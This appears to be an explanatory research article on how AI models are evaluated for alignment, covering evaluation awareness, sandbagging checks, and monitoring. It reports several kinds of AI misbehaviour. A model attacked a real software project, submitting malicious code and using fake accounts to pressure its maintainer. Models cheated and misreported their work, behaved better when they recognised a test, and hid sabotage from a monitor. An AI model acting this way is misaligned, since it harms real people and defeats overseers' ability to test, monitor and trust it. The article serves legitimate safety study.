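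When evaluators check an ordinary model, they don't know what share of cases they catch. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes such a check. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities, and researchers reviewed the ones it flagged and found no explicit sandbagging. The true rate of explicit sandbagging is unlikely to be above 0.3% if Sonnet would have caught every case, but it could be as high as 1.5% if Sonnet would have caught only one in five.

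Anthropic also looked for tasks on which the model got worse during training, since a model that learned to sandbag partway through would show such a drop. It found drops on eight of about 200 tasks. Six had ordinary causes, such as refusals. Anthropic did not fully understand the other two but thought they were probably harmless. It acknowledges that this kind of assessment could easily miss subtle sandbagging that the model never mentions.

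### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, can make a behavioral comparison misleading even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose two versions of a model both misbehave in 10% of real tasks and 10% of the tests they don't recognise, but never in tests they do recognise. If the old version recognises 20% of tests and the new one 90%, they will misbehave in 8% and 1% of tests. The judge would report both figures correctly, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the new version was much safer. More tests or expert labels would not help, because the models behave differently in tests than in real tasks.

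In January 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. It found no egregious misalignment, but the model often wrote that it was being tested. Apollo decided it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and declined to give a formal assessment.

AISI measured how well Opus 4.6 recognises tests in two ways. Shown two conversations and asked which was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, Opus 4.5 72% and Sonnet 4.5 62% (d' of about 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4). Shown one conversation at a time, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the tests, Opus 4.5 12.5% and Sonnet 4.5 15%. The single-conversation results alone could mean that Opus 4.6 was more inclined to answer "test", but having to choose between two conversations largely removes that explanation.

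However, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions while working on AISI's tasks, compared with about 11% for the two older models. Someone who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness of being tested had fallen. Apollo saw many such remarks in its own tests, so their frequency also depends on the scenario.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

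One response is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) created test conversations that the models they studied could not reliably distinguish from real use. Evaluators need to check this again for each new model, which may recognize tests that earlier models could not.

### Replaying a real attack

A natural case came to light in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing how well models could hack. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The test gave the model internet access and disabled its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine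 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work so far, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue. They also asked it directly about the attack. With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. When left to continue, however, it attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

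In a review of earlier research, Kaplan describes a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat-style requests made a misaligned model look aligned in chat, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Asking a model about its conduct can therefore give a very different result from watching it work. Kaplan's drift tests relied on questions in a chat, so they could miss this kind of disposition.

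Järviniemi and colleagues then gave eight models 100 new simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
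| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score but may have different dispositions. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked difficult, it might attack in a situation where attacking was easy. A judge who counted only attacks would not notice this difference.

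The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

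If Opus 5 were as inclined to attack as Mythos 5 but never did so when it recognised a test, it would have to recognise about 98% of the exercises as tests for its attack rate to be 1% rather than 60%. Some real improvement therefore seems likely, but recognising far fewer tests would still make the later models look safer than they are.

A model may also behave worse because it thinks its environment is not real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it saw were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But an evaluator cannot dismiss an attack just because the model believes its target is simulated. In the original incident, Mythos 5 said that the people it was attacking were simulated, but they were real.

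### Knowing what the test measures

Evaluation awareness does not always make a model look better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations during real use at OpenAI. In the tests, agents encountered warnings, restrictions or obstacles partway through long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified what the test was measuring.

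Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being tested made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true purpose raised their scores substantially, and giving them a false purpose lowered their scores. Such a gap between testing and use distorts a comparison of two models if one is better at guessing the purpose.

A small experiment with newer models fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that invited cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but hardly changed the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). Because the line told the models both that they were being tested and what the test measured, the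 experiment does not show which of the two mattered. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative.

The same experiment shows how easily a human judge can go wrong. Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on the author's wider set of tasks that the few cases the automatic grader flagged looked like false alarms. The model's account of its work supported that impression. On closer reading, the author found that the model had misreported numbers in its code and the grader was right.

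### Evidence from a model's reasoning and internals

Evaluators can look for signs of a hidden disposition in the model's written reasoning. UK AISI gave models a history of work in which they had already reasoned about sabotage. In 65% of the cases where Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but presented the work to users as harmless, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A judge who read only the final account would miss these cases.

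Reading a model's reasoning can also help a weaker judge. Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a long task and a harmful side task without alerting a weaker monitor, Claude Sonnet 4. The model succeeded unnoticed in 18% of runs when the monitor could read its reasoning, and in 46% when it could plan without the monitor seeing. The other runs include some in which the model failed at the side task, so these figures do not show how often the monitor caught it. Opus 4.6 also mentioned the side task in its reasoning much less often than Opus 4.5 did (26% against 74%), which suggests that reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence.

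A model's reasoning can mislead a judge even if the model is not trying to hide anything. In the AISI replays, Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers use such files too. Every argument that Järviniemi and colleagues classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. In a separate incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behavior, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it. The models explicitly considered real-world harm in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked.

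Internal activity does not depend on what a model chooses to write. To study evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, Anthropic recorded the model's activity when it read that it was being tested and when it read that it was having a conversation. The difference between the two recordings gives a direction in the model's internal activity associated with being tested. Researchers then weakened activity along that direction during the model's usual safety tests.

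The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved moderately more. Its rate of misaligned behavior rose above the normal rate for Opus 4.5 but stayed below that for Sonnet 4.5. The largest increases were in cooperating with harmful requests and instructions. Weakening random directions had much smaller effects, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the change. However, weakening three other directions related to evaluation awareness also had little effect.

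Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave better when it suspects a test, in which case ordinary tests understate how often it would help with misuse. Suspicion may instead be part of how it recognises misuse in general, in which case it would protect real users too. The experiment cannot tell which is right, because nobody knows how the model behaves in comparable real cases.

Researchers can check a method for revealing hidden dispositions by planting one in a model. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting its internal activity made it behave during a test as it did in real use, which the researchers could confirm because they had trained the difference themselves. If nobody had planted the disposition, evaluators would need evidence from real use to make the same check.
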